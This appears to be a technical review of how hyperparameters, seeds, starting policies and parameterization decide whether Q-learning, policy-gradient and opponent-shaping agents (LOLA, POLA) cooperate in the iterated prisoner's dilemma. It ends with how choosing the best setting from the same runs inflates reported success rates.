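*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* simulates two Q-learners with separate tables instead of a shared one, playing for a million rounds with constant exploration. The learning rate α and exploration rate ε each take ten values from 0.01 to 0.1. Each pair of values is tested on 1,500 combinations of payoffs and discount factor, with 100 games for each combination. Cooperative pairs begin to appear once a game is favourable enough to cooperation, and this threshold rises with α and ε.

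The criterion uses p*, the size of the always-defect basin introduced earlier. For any payoffs,

p* = (1 − γ)(P − S) / [(R − P) − (1 − γ)(T − P) + (1 − γ)(P − S)].

The criterion in the paper compares how strongly a population would drift towards grim trigger and towards always defect if better-earning strategies spread. It simplifies to

(1 − p*)³(1 + p*) / [p*³(2 − p*)] > K(α) × ε × γ/(1 − γ).

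K(α) is fitted to the simulations and grows from about 31 at α = 0.01 to 333 at 0.05 and 1,429 at 0.1. The table gives the largest ε at which the formula predicts cooperation in a game with T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and γ = 0.8, where only S, the payoff for cooperating alone, varies. "Any" means every tested value up to 0.1, and "none" means that the largest ε is below 0.01.

| α | S = 0 | S = −1 | S = −3 |
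|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Any | Any | Any |
| 0.03 | Any | Any | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | Any | 0.078 | 0.011 |
| 0.10 | Any | 0.018 | None |

These limits are rough, since the fitted border misses the simulated one by about 1.2 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about three in ε. But the pattern explains why two papers can disagree about how sensitive Q-learners are to these settings. In the first column, a researcher could vary both settings over the whole range and conclude that they don't matter, while the same sweep in the last column would go from success to failure.

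The success rates also depend on how success is defined, and the definition does not require reciprocity. A pair counts as cooperative if mutual defection is not permanent and neither player ends up as the lone cooperator more than half the time. Win-stay lose-shift pairs, pairs that always cooperate, and pairs that alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection all qualify, but grim-trigger pairs do not. As games become more favourable, always-cooperate pairs tend to replace win-stay lose-shift pairs, so the highest success rates can include many agents that would not respond to a defection.

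The main simulations started every value at the worth of permanent cooperation. When all values instead started at zero, the payoff for mutual defection in these games, fewer pairs cooperated throughout, but the border did not move.

The discount factor can have a similarly large effect outside the IPD. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) reports that a profit-based collusion index rises from 0.20 at γ = 0.1 to 0.65 at γ = 0.95 in a pricing game with two Q-learners.

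### Runs that switch between cooperation and defection

Scoring a run by its final Q-tables assumes that the agents have settled, but in Compte's simulations they never do. His learners don't remember past moves, so each keeps only two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. They can't respond to the other player's last move, so they can't reciprocate in the sense used here, but they can still cooperate for long stretches.

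The payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2.5 for a lone defector and −0.5 for a lone cooperator. Compte scales the values so that permanent mutual defection is worth 1, and starts each agent with a value of 0.95 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The typical run below uses α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

1. Both agents defect for a long time. An agent that explores alone only confirms that defecting is better.
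2. Both explore at about the same time, cooperation earns 2 for each of them, and a cooperative phase begins.
3. One agent's value for defecting overtakes its value for cooperating before the other's does. A disorganised phase follows, with a mixture of one-sided and mutual defections.
4. The mixture brings the two agents' values back into line, and often they start cooperating again together. If the phase lasts too long, the values fall below 1 and the agents return to step 1.

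At these settings, the agents jointly cooperated in about 16% of the 10,000 rounds. Whether such a run counts as a success depends on which rounds the summary statistic covers.

Compte also reports how often agents escaped from mutual defection at least once within 10,000 rounds.

| α | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 20% | 47% | 86% |
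| 0.5 | 27% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

At α = 0.3 and ε = 0.15, the outcome depends heavily on the seed, with 47% of runs escaping within 10,000 rounds. Run length matters too. If the chance of escape is the same in every round, that share would rise to 72% after 20,000 rounds and 96% after 50,000.

Larger steps and more exploration help in this table, the opposite of the other two maps. The starting values explain much of the difference. Bertrand and colleagues' learners start with a value for cooperating above the value of mutual defection, so they drift into cooperation without needing luck, and exploration mostly hinders them. Compte's learners start with a value for cooperating slightly below that of mutual defection, so only joint exploration can get them out of defection. But exploration also breaks up cooperation once it has started. At α = 0.5, the average reward peaks at 1.18 when ε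 is 0.075 and falls to 1.07 when ε is 0.2, even though every run escapes defection at the higher rate.

A small bias towards cooperation can substantially raise an agent's payoff. Compte let an agent cooperate whenever its value for cooperating, plus a bonus, exceeded its value for defecting. When only one player had a bonus, set at 0.04, that player earned 1.45 on average, compared with about 1.16 when neither player had one.

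Memoryless learners can fail even when the other player isn't learning. Compte paired one with a fixed partner that follows a loose, random version of tit-for-tat. Always cooperating would have earned about 1.58 a round, but the learner, starting from mutual defection, earned between 0.88 and 1.05 at all twelve combinations of α and ε.

### Exploration in a population that shares one network

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a much larger system of 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent sees only its own last move and its neighbours' last moves. All the agents use and train a single deep Q-network, a neural network that replaces the Q-table, so they are copies of one learner, as in Bertrand and colleagues' self-play.

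A temperature controls how much the agents explore. At a high temperature they choose almost at random, and at a low one they nearly always make the higher-valued move. The temperature falls steadily during training, and Weng and Lee measure exploration strength as its average over the first half of training. They then switch learning off and record how often agents cooperate, averaging over 30 seeds. Cooperation was fairly high up to a strength of about 0.2 and fell steadily beyond that. The fall was worse when the payoffs favoured defection more.

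Cooperation still failed at high exploration after changes to the size of the network's hidden layer, the replay buffer (the store of past experience that the network trains on), the discount factor, the loss function or the optimizer. Each setting was tested with 30 seeds. This is a strong result, and most papers on cooperation lack this kind of check.

Settings other than exploration also affect cooperation. At low exploration, larger networks and larger buffers increased cooperation, and the discount factor changed its level. One optimizer, RMSprop, gave less cooperation at every exploration strength. Weng and Lee list learning rates among the settings they varied, but their appendix describes no such test. This is an important omission because the learning rate matters so much for tabular Q-learners.

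Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which has to learn from 900 agents' exploration at once. Their evidence is mixed. When they gave the network the current temperature and training progress as inputs, cooperation stopped falling as exploration increased. That fits the explanation, because the same observation can mean different things early and late in training. They also split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. The groups seemed to recover somewhat at high exploration, but they cooperated far less to begin with. Weng and Lee had to define collapse as cooperation below 15% for the groups and below 55% for the single network, which makes it hard to say that sharing less helped.

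The collapse also reportedly persists when agents stop exploring after training, but this check used a temperature of 1. Under the paper's formula, that makes play more random than the 0.1 used in the main experiments, so the check doesn't test purely greedy play.

### Deep Q-networks and policy gradients in pairs

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of moves directly instead of estimating what each move is worth. Barnett and Burden compared one such method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), with deep Q-networks (DQN) in the IPD, using the usual payoffs and 100 rounds per game. They varied the learning rate and discount factor. Their main measure is TFT similarity, the share of randomly generated situations in which an agent makes the move TFT would make. Agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect both score 0.5.

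Barnett and Burden first trained agents against opponents that don't learn. Against a plain tit-for-tat (TFT) player, agents often learned to always cooperate or always defect, depending on the settings. No setting produced anything like TFT, and agents had no reason to learn it, because a TFT opponent never defects against an agent that always cooperates. Barnett and Burden then used an opponent that plays TFT until a random round and defects after that, which makes retaliation worth learning. TFT similarity rose as high as 0.85, but only within a band of learning rates. Outside that band, DQN agents mostly learned to always defect. The PPO agent closest to TFT had a learning rate of 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0.96, but a neighbouring setting of 0.0003 and 0.95 gave a policy unrelated to TFT.

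A jump like that can come from the settings or from the seed, and only repeated runs at both settings can tell which.

When both agents learned, the DQN pairs settled on always defecting, and the PPO pairs defected most of the time, though less consistently. When two agents always defect, each one's move matches the other's last move, so a behavioural score based on their own games can misleadingly make them look like tit-for-tat (TFT) players.

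Barnett and Burden suspected that the fixed game length was discouraging cooperation, because in a game with a known last round the only equilibrium outcome is defection throughout. They let games end at a random round instead, and cooperation did not improve. But their games still had a maximum of 100 rounds, so the argument for defecting in the last possible round, and then in the one before it, still applies. A fair test needs a constant chance of continuing after every round. Their abstract also reports isolated "oases" of mutual cooperation among pairs of learners, where small changes to the hyperparameters sharply reduce it.

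Policy-gradient learners have a further reason to get stuck in defection. A newly initialised agent cooperates about equally often whatever the other player did, so its reciprocity r is close to 0, and by Wolfe and Plotkin's condition the other player gains by cooperating less. The usual parameterization then makes returning to cooperation very slow. If the probability of cooperating p comes from passing a number θ through a logistic function, a small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01. These agents also explore less as they defect more, because they explore only through the randomness of their own policies. Two agents at p = 0.01 both cooperate in one round out of 10,000 on average, whereas a Q-learner with constant ε keeps exploring at the same rate however strongly it prefers defection.

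### Do independent learners reliably defect?

In the usual experiments, two freshly initialised networks learn separately with a policy-gradient or deep Q-learning method, and Foerster and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Barnett and Burden all found that they mostly defect. Tabular Q-learners with one round of memory, however, often cooperate if they start with high Q-values, explore rarely and play a game in which a lone cooperator doesn't lose too much. Some of the remaining disagreement between studies comes from scoring, since win-stay lose-shift counts as a success in the Q-learning papers but as a failure under the rule that agents must find tit-for-tat.

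Zhao and colleagues note that the starting point matters for naive policy-gradient learners too. A paper that uses independent learners as its failing baseline should therefore report their starting values or policies, exploration schedule, learning rate and run length.

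## What tips opponent-shaping learners towards cooperation or defection

LOLA adds a term to a naive learner's update that accounts for how the agent's own behaviour affects what the other agent learns. Pairs of LOLA agents often reach tit-for-tat (TFT), but they can also end in mutual defection. The outcome depends on the step size each agent assumes the other will take, how the policies are parameterised, the starting policies and the random seed.

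### The LOLA update

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters, the numbers that define their policies. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) are the total discounted rewards the agents can expect. The symbol ∇₁ means the slope with respect to agent 1's parameters, so ∇₁V₁ gives the direction in which agent 1 can change its own policy to raise its reward fastest. A naive learner moves that way with a step size δ, its learning rate:

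θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

Foerster and colleagues derive the LOLA update as follows.

1. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take a naive step of size η, so Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂.
2. Agent 1 tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after that step, instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂).
3. For a small Δθ₂, this reward is roughly V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁, the current reward plus whatever agent 1 gains or loses from agent 2's step. (The ᵀ only lines the numbers up for multiplication.)
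4. Taking the slope with respect to θ₁, while holding ∇₂V₁ fixed, gives the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The last term is the shaping term. Its first factor measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and its second measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 wants to change. The learning rate δ multiplies everything, but η multiplies only the shaping term, so η sets the weight of shaping relative to the ordinary gradient, and at η = 0 the agent is a naive learner.

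A simplified game shows what the shaping term does. Suppose agent 2 cooperates at rate y and agent 1 at rate x + r·y, where x is unconditional cooperation and r is reciprocity. Cooperating costs c and gives the other agent b, so

V₁ = b·y − c(x + r·y) and V₂ = b(x + r·y) − c·y.

A naive agent 1 lowers both x and r, because each costs it something. The shaping term for x is zero, since unconditional cooperation gives agent 2 no reason to change. For r it is b(b − c·r), so the LOLA update changes r by

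δ [−c·y + η·b(b − c·r)].

In Zhao and colleagues' game at f = 4/3, b = 2/3 and c = 1/3. If agent 2 cooperates half the time and agent 1 does not reciprocate (y = 0.5, r = 0), the bracket is −0.167 + 0.444η.

| Assumed opponent step η | Push on reciprocity r |
|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | −0.167 |
| 0.1 | −0.122 |
| 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.278 |
| 3 | +1.167 |

Below η = 0.375 the agent becomes less reciprocal, just as a naive learner does, and no choice of δ can reverse that.

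The threshold also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Tripling them, which turns this game into the one in the LOLA paper, triples the naive term and multiplies the shaping term by nine, so the threshold falls to 0.125. Summing rewards over rounds instead of averaging them has a similar effect, since the sum is 25 times the average at a discount factor of 0.96. Comparing η across papers therefore requires putting their payoffs on the same scale.

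Papers also differ in what they call LOLA. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, differentiates the whole expression in step 2 without the approximation. To first order, this adds a third term, which adjusts agent 1's policy to the policy agent 2 is expected to have after its step. Zhao and colleagues also use this direct version, which they found easier to implement and generally more consistent.

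### The 2017 results

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), where mutual cooperation earns −1 a round and mutual defection −2. With exact gradients, LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 a round. When the agents estimated the gradients from sampled games, the average fell to −1.17 and the standard deviation rose from 0.19 to 0.34. If every run had ended at exactly −1 or −2, about 3 of the 50 pairs would have defected with exact gradients and 8 or 9 with estimated ones.

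The paper's percentages for playing TFT, including LOLA's 81.0%, are probably average matches with TFT across situations. As noted earlier, they don't fit the rewards if they are shares of runs. A pair that always defects acts as a TFT pair would in exactly one of the five situations, the one after mutual defection, so it would score 20%. The naive learners with sampled slopes scored 20.0%, with an average reward of −1.98 and no spread.

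Foerster and colleagues also ran ten pairs of agents on the Coin Game. About 80% of the coins the LOLA agents took were their own colour, compared with 50% for agents that collect coins indiscriminately. The share fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's policies from observed moves.

In the years since, researchers have found several ways to make LOLA fail.

### How large a step to assume

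Hutter measured the effect of η directly. His agents play a single prisoner's dilemma between updates, but each can predict how the other will act against it. An agent responds to its prediction with some probability, capped at 0.999, and otherwise moves without one. An agent that nearly always predicts and then copies the predicted move is the one-shot counterpart of TFT. Each agent gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 40 and the other gets 0.

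With δ fixed at 1, Hutter tried seven values of η from 0.1 to 100, with 100 runs of 1,000 updates for each.

- At the smallest values of η, the agents behaved like naive learners and defected.
- At η of about 3, nearly every pair cooperated.
- Beyond that, other outcomes became more common again, although mutual cooperation remained the most likely.

He repeated the sweep in an ordinary IPD with a discount factor of 0.99, using the average reward per round. Mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome for η between about 1 and 10.

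In the one-shot game, final payoffs change little when η is near its best value. Two LOLA agents earned an average of 28.80 each with η = 1, 29.79 with η = 3, and 28.98 with η = 10, but only 23.89 with η = 30. A researcher could therefore conclude that LOLA is insensitive to η after trying a few values around 3, or that it is useless after starting at 0.1.

Hutter also found that an agent can't profit in the prisoner's dilemma by assuming a larger step than its opponent does. An agent with η = 3 earned 29.37 against one with η = 1, which earned 29.55, a difference well within the error bars.

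### The assumed opponent and the real one

The LOLA update assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents train together. Zhao and colleagues credit Willi and colleagues (2022) with pointing out this inconsistency.

The tandem game, which Letcher and colleagues introduced in 2018 and Hutter analyses, makes the consequence easy to calculate. Each agent picks one number, x or y. Agent 1 earns −(x + y)² + 2x and agent 2 earns −(x + y)² + 2y, so each would like a large number for itself while the other picks a small one. Two naive learners come to rest at x + y = 1. Two LOLA learners with the same η below 1/2 come to rest at

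x + y = (1 − 2η + 4η²)/(1 − 2η)².

At that point, each agent still expects the other to take a naive step of η(2 − 2(x + y)).

| η | x + y at rest | Combined reward | Step each expects from the other | Step the other takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | −0.82 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | −12 | −1 | 0 |

Each LOLA agent keeps its number too high because it expects the other to lower its own, and the other never does. Both agents do worse as the learning step they assume the other will take gets larger.

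One possible fix is for the agent to assume a more sophisticated opponent. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent makes a first-order LOLA update. Replacing one of two first-order agents with a second-order agent lowered both agents' rewards in the IPD, from −1.04 each to −1.14 for the first-order agent and −1.17 for the second-order agent. Two second-order agents would also still be wrong about each other, because each would assume that the other was first-order.

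Willi and colleagues' method, COLA, learns the two agents' update rules together so that the step each agent expects from the other matches the step the other takes. Zhao and colleagues point out that COLA still uses ordinary gradients, so its updates depend on how the policies are parameterized. Their own method, POLA, removes most of that dependence but leaves the agents' assumptions about each other's updates inconsistent.

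Another method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), shrinks the shaping term whenever it would conflict too strongly with the rest of the update. In Hutter's tandem-game runs, two SOS agents earned more than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent, so choosing between the two methods is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

#### Why a wrong assumption can still lead to cooperation

If LOLA agents always make a wrong assumption about each other, it is odd that they cooperate at all. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that depends on the assumption being only slightly wrong.

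They first trained a shaping agent against naive learners only, and it learned extortion. An extortion policy leaves the opponent better off cooperating than defecting, but keeps most of the gain for itself. Press and Dyson described such policies in 2012, and one of them, for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after mutual cooperation;
- 1/2 after only the other player defected;
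- 7/26 after only the extorter defected;
- 0 after mutual defection.

Against this policy, a player who always cooperates earns 1.91 a round while the extorter earns 3.73. A player who always defects ends up with 1, as does the extorter. A naive learner therefore has reason to cooperate, even though the extorter earns more. But two copies of this policy soon both defect in the same round, and neither cooperates after that, so each earns 1.

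If agent 2 plays a fixed extortion policy, agent 1 earns more by cooperating than by defecting. When both agents extort, each agent's naive gradient against its actual opponent therefore pushes it towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues had two agents trained to extort naive learners play each other, and the agents shifted from extortion to cooperation.

When LOLA assumes that its opponent takes a small learning step, its update pushes the agent towards both extortion and cooperation. The shaping term pushes it towards extortion and away from mutual defection. The push towards cooperation arises because the simulated opponent stays close to the real one, which is also an extorter. If LOLA instead simulates many naive learning steps, the simulated opponent ends up far from the real one and only the push towards extortion remains.

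Meulemans and colleagues tested this in an IPD with exact gradients and 64 seeds per setting. LOLA pairs cooperated with few imagined steps but earned low rewards with many. A new naive learner trained against one of the resulting policies, from a run with 20 imagined steps, was drawn into cooperating on unfair terms, so the agents weren't simply defecting. The pairs with many imagined steps did better when Meulemans and colleagues added the naive gradient against the real opponent to the update. This test is the most convincing because it restores only the ingredient that is missing according to the explanation.

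This also fits Hutter's sweep, because one large assumed step moves the imagined opponent away from the real one much as many small steps do. However, most pairs in his game still cooperated at high η.

### One policy, many sets of numbers

A memory-one agent usually stores one score for each of the five situations and passes each score through a logistic function to get a probability. If it instead stored half of each score and doubled it before use, it could represent exactly the same policies, but one gradient step would change every score four times as much. The slope with respect to the stored number would be twice as large, and each change in the stored number would change the score by twice as much.

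That only changes the speed. Zhao and colleagues give an example that also changes the direction. Their transformed agent stores five new numbers, one for each situation. Its score for "only the other defected" is the number stored for that situation. Each of the other four scores is the number stored for its own situation minus twice the number stored for "only the other defected". The agent can still represent every policy it could before.

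Suppose the gradient pushes every score of the ordinary tabular agent down by one unit, towards defecting everywhere. If the transformed agent's scores are a matrix Q times its stored numbers, the same gradient step instead changes its scores by QQᵀ times the original gradient. The table also shows what happens to a push towards TFT.

| What just happened | Push towards defecting, ordinary | Same push, transformed | Push towards TFT, ordinary | Same push, transformed |
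|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (opening move) | −1 | −15 | +1 | +11 |
| Both cooperated | −1 | −15 | +1 | +11 |
| Only the other defected | −1 | **+7** | −1 | −5 |
| Only this player defected | −1 | −15 | +1 | +11 |
| Both defected | −1 | −15 | −1 | **+9** |

The push towards defecting becomes a push to defect everywhere except after being exploited, when the agent cooperates more. The push towards tit-for-tat becomes a push to cooperate after mutual defection, which a tit-for-tat player never does.

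LOLA on the transformed numbers learned a policy that matches the first of these distortions. For reward factors f from 1.1 to 1.4, Zhao and colleagues report average cooperation of 0.96 or 0.97 after a round in which only the other agent defected, and 0.00 in every other situation. Two such agents defect in the opening round and keep defecting, because there is never a round in which only one of them defects. The match suggests that the ordinary pressure to defect decided the outcome, although the example above leaves out the shaping term.

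LOLA can update the same policy differently depending on the parameters that produce it. Neural networks have this problem even when nobody transforms their parameters, because many sets of weights produce the same policy. Zhao and colleagues took two networks of the same design, with different weights but the same policy, and applied one LOLA update to each with the same settings. The resulting policies were very different. A seed that sets the starting weights can therefore affect a LOLA run even when it doesn't change the starting policy.

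### POLA's proximal fix

An ordinary gradient step has a second description. If g is the slope, the step θ + δg is the θ′ that maximises

g·(θ′ − θ) − |θ′ − θ|²/(2δ).

The agent moves as far as it can in a promising direction, subject to a penalty for distance. That distance is measured between sets of policy parameters, so the update depends on how the policy is encoded.

POLA keeps the same idea but measures distance between policies. Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for cooperation probabilities p before and p′ after is

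p ln(p/p′) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)).

Changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a divergence of about 0.020, whatever weights produce those probabilities. Agent 1 chooses the policy that maximises its reward after agent 2's response, minus β_out times the divergence from its old policy. It assumes that agent 2 solves the same kind of problem with its own penalty, β_in. A larger penalty means a shorter step, so raising β_out acts like lowering δ, and raising β_in acts like lowering η. Zhao and colleagues prove that two encodings of the same pair of policies give the same new policy, provided each of these problems has a single best solution.

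The problems usually can't be solved exactly. One approximation, outer POLA, has agent 2 take one ordinary gradient step and agent 1 take many small steps on its penalised objective until it settles. Agent 2's step still depends on the encoding, so the fix is incomplete.

#### Results in the one-step IPD

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on games with reward factors from 1.1 to 1.6, counting how many of 20 runs met their "finds TFT" (tit-for-tat) criterion. They started all policies near random, whether tables or networks, so starting behaviour can't explain the differences. They tuned both methods and showed the best settings for each.

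Tuned LOLA with an ordinary table learned TFT in every run at every factor above 1. It failed with neural networks at the lower factors, and failed completely on the transformed table. Outer POLA learned TFT with both tables and networks, and kept most of its success on the transformed table. The average policies show the same pattern. Each cell gives the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation, then after only the other agent defected.

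| Factor f | LOLA, table | LOLA, network | LOLA, transformed | POLA, network | POLA, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.26 |
| 1.25 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.06, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.96 | 1.00, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.23 |
| 1.33 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.06 | 0.00, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.45 | 1.00, 0.30 |
| 1.4 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.88, 0.37 | 0.00, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.44 | 1.00, 0.33 |
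| 1.6 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.41 | 0.10, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.28 | 1.00, 0.20 |

The reward factor f matters because, under Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, the reciprocity r that makes cooperation worthwhile falls from 0.82 at f = 1.1 to 0.25 at f = 1.6. A LOLA network that distorts the shaping term may still reach 0.25. A researcher who tested LOLA networks only at f = 1.6 would have concluded that networks do not hinder cooperation.

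Tabular LOLA's perfect score also depends on the step sizes. Zhao and colleagues report that LOLA always moves an ordinary table towards reciprocating when it starts near random and η is large enough, and that a large enough learning rate then brings it to TFT. These learning rates don't work for networks or the transformed table. Hutter's payoffs per round are about 30 times theirs, so an η that is large in their setup isn't necessarily large in his.

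In a further experiment, agents stored their own policies as ordinary tables but modelled the opponent's policy as a table, a neural network or a transformed table. At f = 1.33, LOLA learned reciprocity with the table and neural-network models, but with the transformed table it cooperated with probability only 0.23 after mutual cooperation. POLA's probability was 1.00 with all three. So whether LOLA cooperates can depend on how the agent assumes its opponent stores a policy, which the agent usually can't observe. The neural-network model of the opponent did no harm, which suggests that networks hinder LOLA mainly through the agent's own update. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the opponent's assumed step usually points towards plain defection, which is hard to distort, while the agent's own step has to learn reciprocity.

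#### Longer memory and the Coin Game

LOLA agents with recurrent networks that see the whole history of play sometimes reciprocated at f = 1.33 over 10 seeds, but often learned to always defect. POLA agents cooperated with each other much more consistently and defected against a scripted defector. Zhao and colleagues plot averages with 95% confidence intervals, so the number of failed LOLA runs is unknown. They tried seven other values of LOLA's assumed opponent step, between 0.005 and 0.2, and got similar or worse results.

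In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the highest cooperative score, while LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin and their later training was highly unstable. The LOLA result appears to contradict the 80% in the LOLA paper, but Zhao and colleagues used a corrected version of the game, a different network and shorter games, and they warn against a direct comparison. They don't report how many seeds they used for the Coin Game, where one run took about a day on a single graphics processor. A run of the full-history IPD took 8 to 10 hours.

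In POLA, as in LOLA, the settings for the opponent's assumed response need the most care. In the full-history IPD, results were similar with β_out at 30, 100 and 200, but they were more sensitive to β_in and to the learning rate inside the assumed opponent step. In the Coin Game, the version that models the opponent needed a different β_in and more assumed steps.

### The same settings with different seeds

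*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) tests LOLA on a harder problem. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each first sees a noisy measure of how different their policies are. An agent that cooperates with similar agents and defects against different ones gives its opponent a reason to cooperate, because an opponent that starts defecting becomes less similar and loses the cooperation. The actions are also complicated, since a network has to approximate one target function to cooperate and another to defect. Losses are 1 if both cooperate fully and 5 if both defect.

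The experiments covered eight learning rates, eight assumed opponent steps and two versions of LOLA, for a total of 128 settings with five seeds each. With both step sizes at 0.001 and the exact version of LOLA, one of the five runs was a clear success: the agents learned to cooperate and kept cooperating partially after they switched to ordinary learning. The other four runs used identical settings, but none produced a significant result. In one, both agents ended marginally below a loss of 5 (4.986 and 4.928), and that small gain vanished as soon as ordinary learning began. In another, the agents cooperated partially for a while but stopped before the end of LOLA training.

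Oesterheld and colleagues then ran 20 new seeds for each of the six settings in which at least three of five runs had ended LOLA training with both agents' losses below 5. They called a run a stable success if both losses stayed below 5 for the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps, and an unstable success if they did so only for the last 50.

| Assumed opponent step | Learning rate | Version | Stable successes | Unstable successes | Average loss in successes |
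|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0003 | Exact | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4.52 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Exact | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | Exact | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3.58 |
| 0.0003 | 0.003 | Approximate | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4.30 |
| 0.0003 | 0.003 | Exact | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 4.51 |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | Approximate | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4.34 |

Even the best setting succeeded in only 12 of 20 runs, and most of those successes were unstable. One setting that had succeeded in at least three of five runs succeeded in only one of 20. The threshold for success was also lenient, since an average loss of 4.5 is much closer to mutual defection than to cooperation.

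The learning curves help explain why the seed matters so much here. Losses often jumped sharply in a single step, even in runs that succeeded, and LOLA could undo cooperation it had already learned. Oesterheld and colleagues note that one relatively successful run would have failed if training had stopped somewhat earlier. The result for such a pair therefore depends on both the seed and when training stops.

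### Starting policies and training partners

Oesterheld and colleagues got much more reliable cooperation by changing where training started. They pretrained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. The resulting agents cooperate with similar opponents and move towards defection as the difference grows. They then trained the two agents against each other with ordinary learning, without opponent shaping. The agents ended up partially cooperating in 26 of 28 runs, compared with none of 26 runs without pretraining.

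The average payoff after pretraining was −2.77, where full cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −5, so the agents lost a good deal of their initial cooperation. But naive learning from a pretrained start was still far more reliable than LOLA from a random one. A paper that pretrains its agents and then applies a shaping method therefore needs a control that applies naive learning to pretrained agents.

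Learners that start out reciprocating don't always keep cooperating. Hutter started his transparent agents close to the one-shot counterpart of tit-for-tat. They responded to a prediction about 95% of the time, and cooperated about 95% of the time after predicting cooperation and about 5% of the time after predicting defection. Over 100 runs, naive learners cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred updates. LOLA learners with the same starting policy were still cooperating after 1,000 updates.

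The naive learners drifted away because their partner reciprocated almost perfectly. Against such a partner, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally than by responding to predictions, since unconditional cooperation prevents accidental rounds of retaliation. Each naive learner therefore relied less on predictions, which made it a worse enforcer and gave its partner less reason to cooperate. For the LOLA agents, the shaping term counteracts this drift, because an agent that stops retaliating would teach its partner to defect. Unconditional cooperators are a bad starting point in the IPD because of the same weakness, but here the learners create it themselves.

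Which LOLA agent did better also depended on small differences in their starting parameters. In pairs with equal settings and random starting parameters, the agent with the higher final payoff averaged 29.19 and the other 28.74. Despite these similar payoffs, their policies clearly differed. The higher-scoring agent often defected when it moved without a prediction, while the other was more forgiving.

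A shaping agent's training partners can matter as much as its own starting policy. Meulemans and colleagues trained groups of agents in the IPD with exact gradients, over 32 seeds. A group of only shaping agents could not escape mutual defection. When the group included naive learners, the shaping agents learned to cooperate with each other, even if they had started by always defecting. Shaping agents first move from defection to extortion because they can shape the naive learners. Interacting with other shaping agents then moves them from extortion to cooperation.

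A mixed group does not guarantee cooperation, though. In a later test with recurrent networks and five seeds, Meulemans and colleagues changed only the learning rule. Agents trained with their own rule cooperated, while those trained with M-FOS, an earlier shaping method by Lu and colleagues (2022), defected. Meulemans and colleagues trace the failure to how M-FOS weighs the reward from the current game against the rewards from later games, after the partner has learned. M-FOS had reached cooperation in its original experiments, but those used small tables and exact payoffs.

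## Choosing hyperparameters without selecting lucky runs

Learning agents are sensitive to their hyperparameters, so researchers normally try several settings, keep the one that worked best and report how often it succeeded. If they use the same runs to choose the setting and to estimate its success rate, the estimate is too high, because that setting did best partly through lucky seeds.

### How picking the best setting inflates its success rate

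Suppose a researcher tries 20 hyperparameter settings with 3 seeds each, and each run has a 50% chance of producing reciprocity whatever the setting. A given setting succeeds in all three runs with probability 1/8, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (7/8)^20, or about 93%. A researcher who selects that setting would report a 100% success rate, but with new seeds it would succeed in only about half of its runs.

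More seeds per setting reduce the inflation, but slowly. The true rate is 50% in every row of this table.

| Seeds per setting | Training runs | Chance that some setting never fails | Average score of the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 93% | 98% |
| 5 | 100 | 47% | 89% |
| 10 | 200 | 2% | 79% |
| 20 | 400 | Below 0.01% | 71% |

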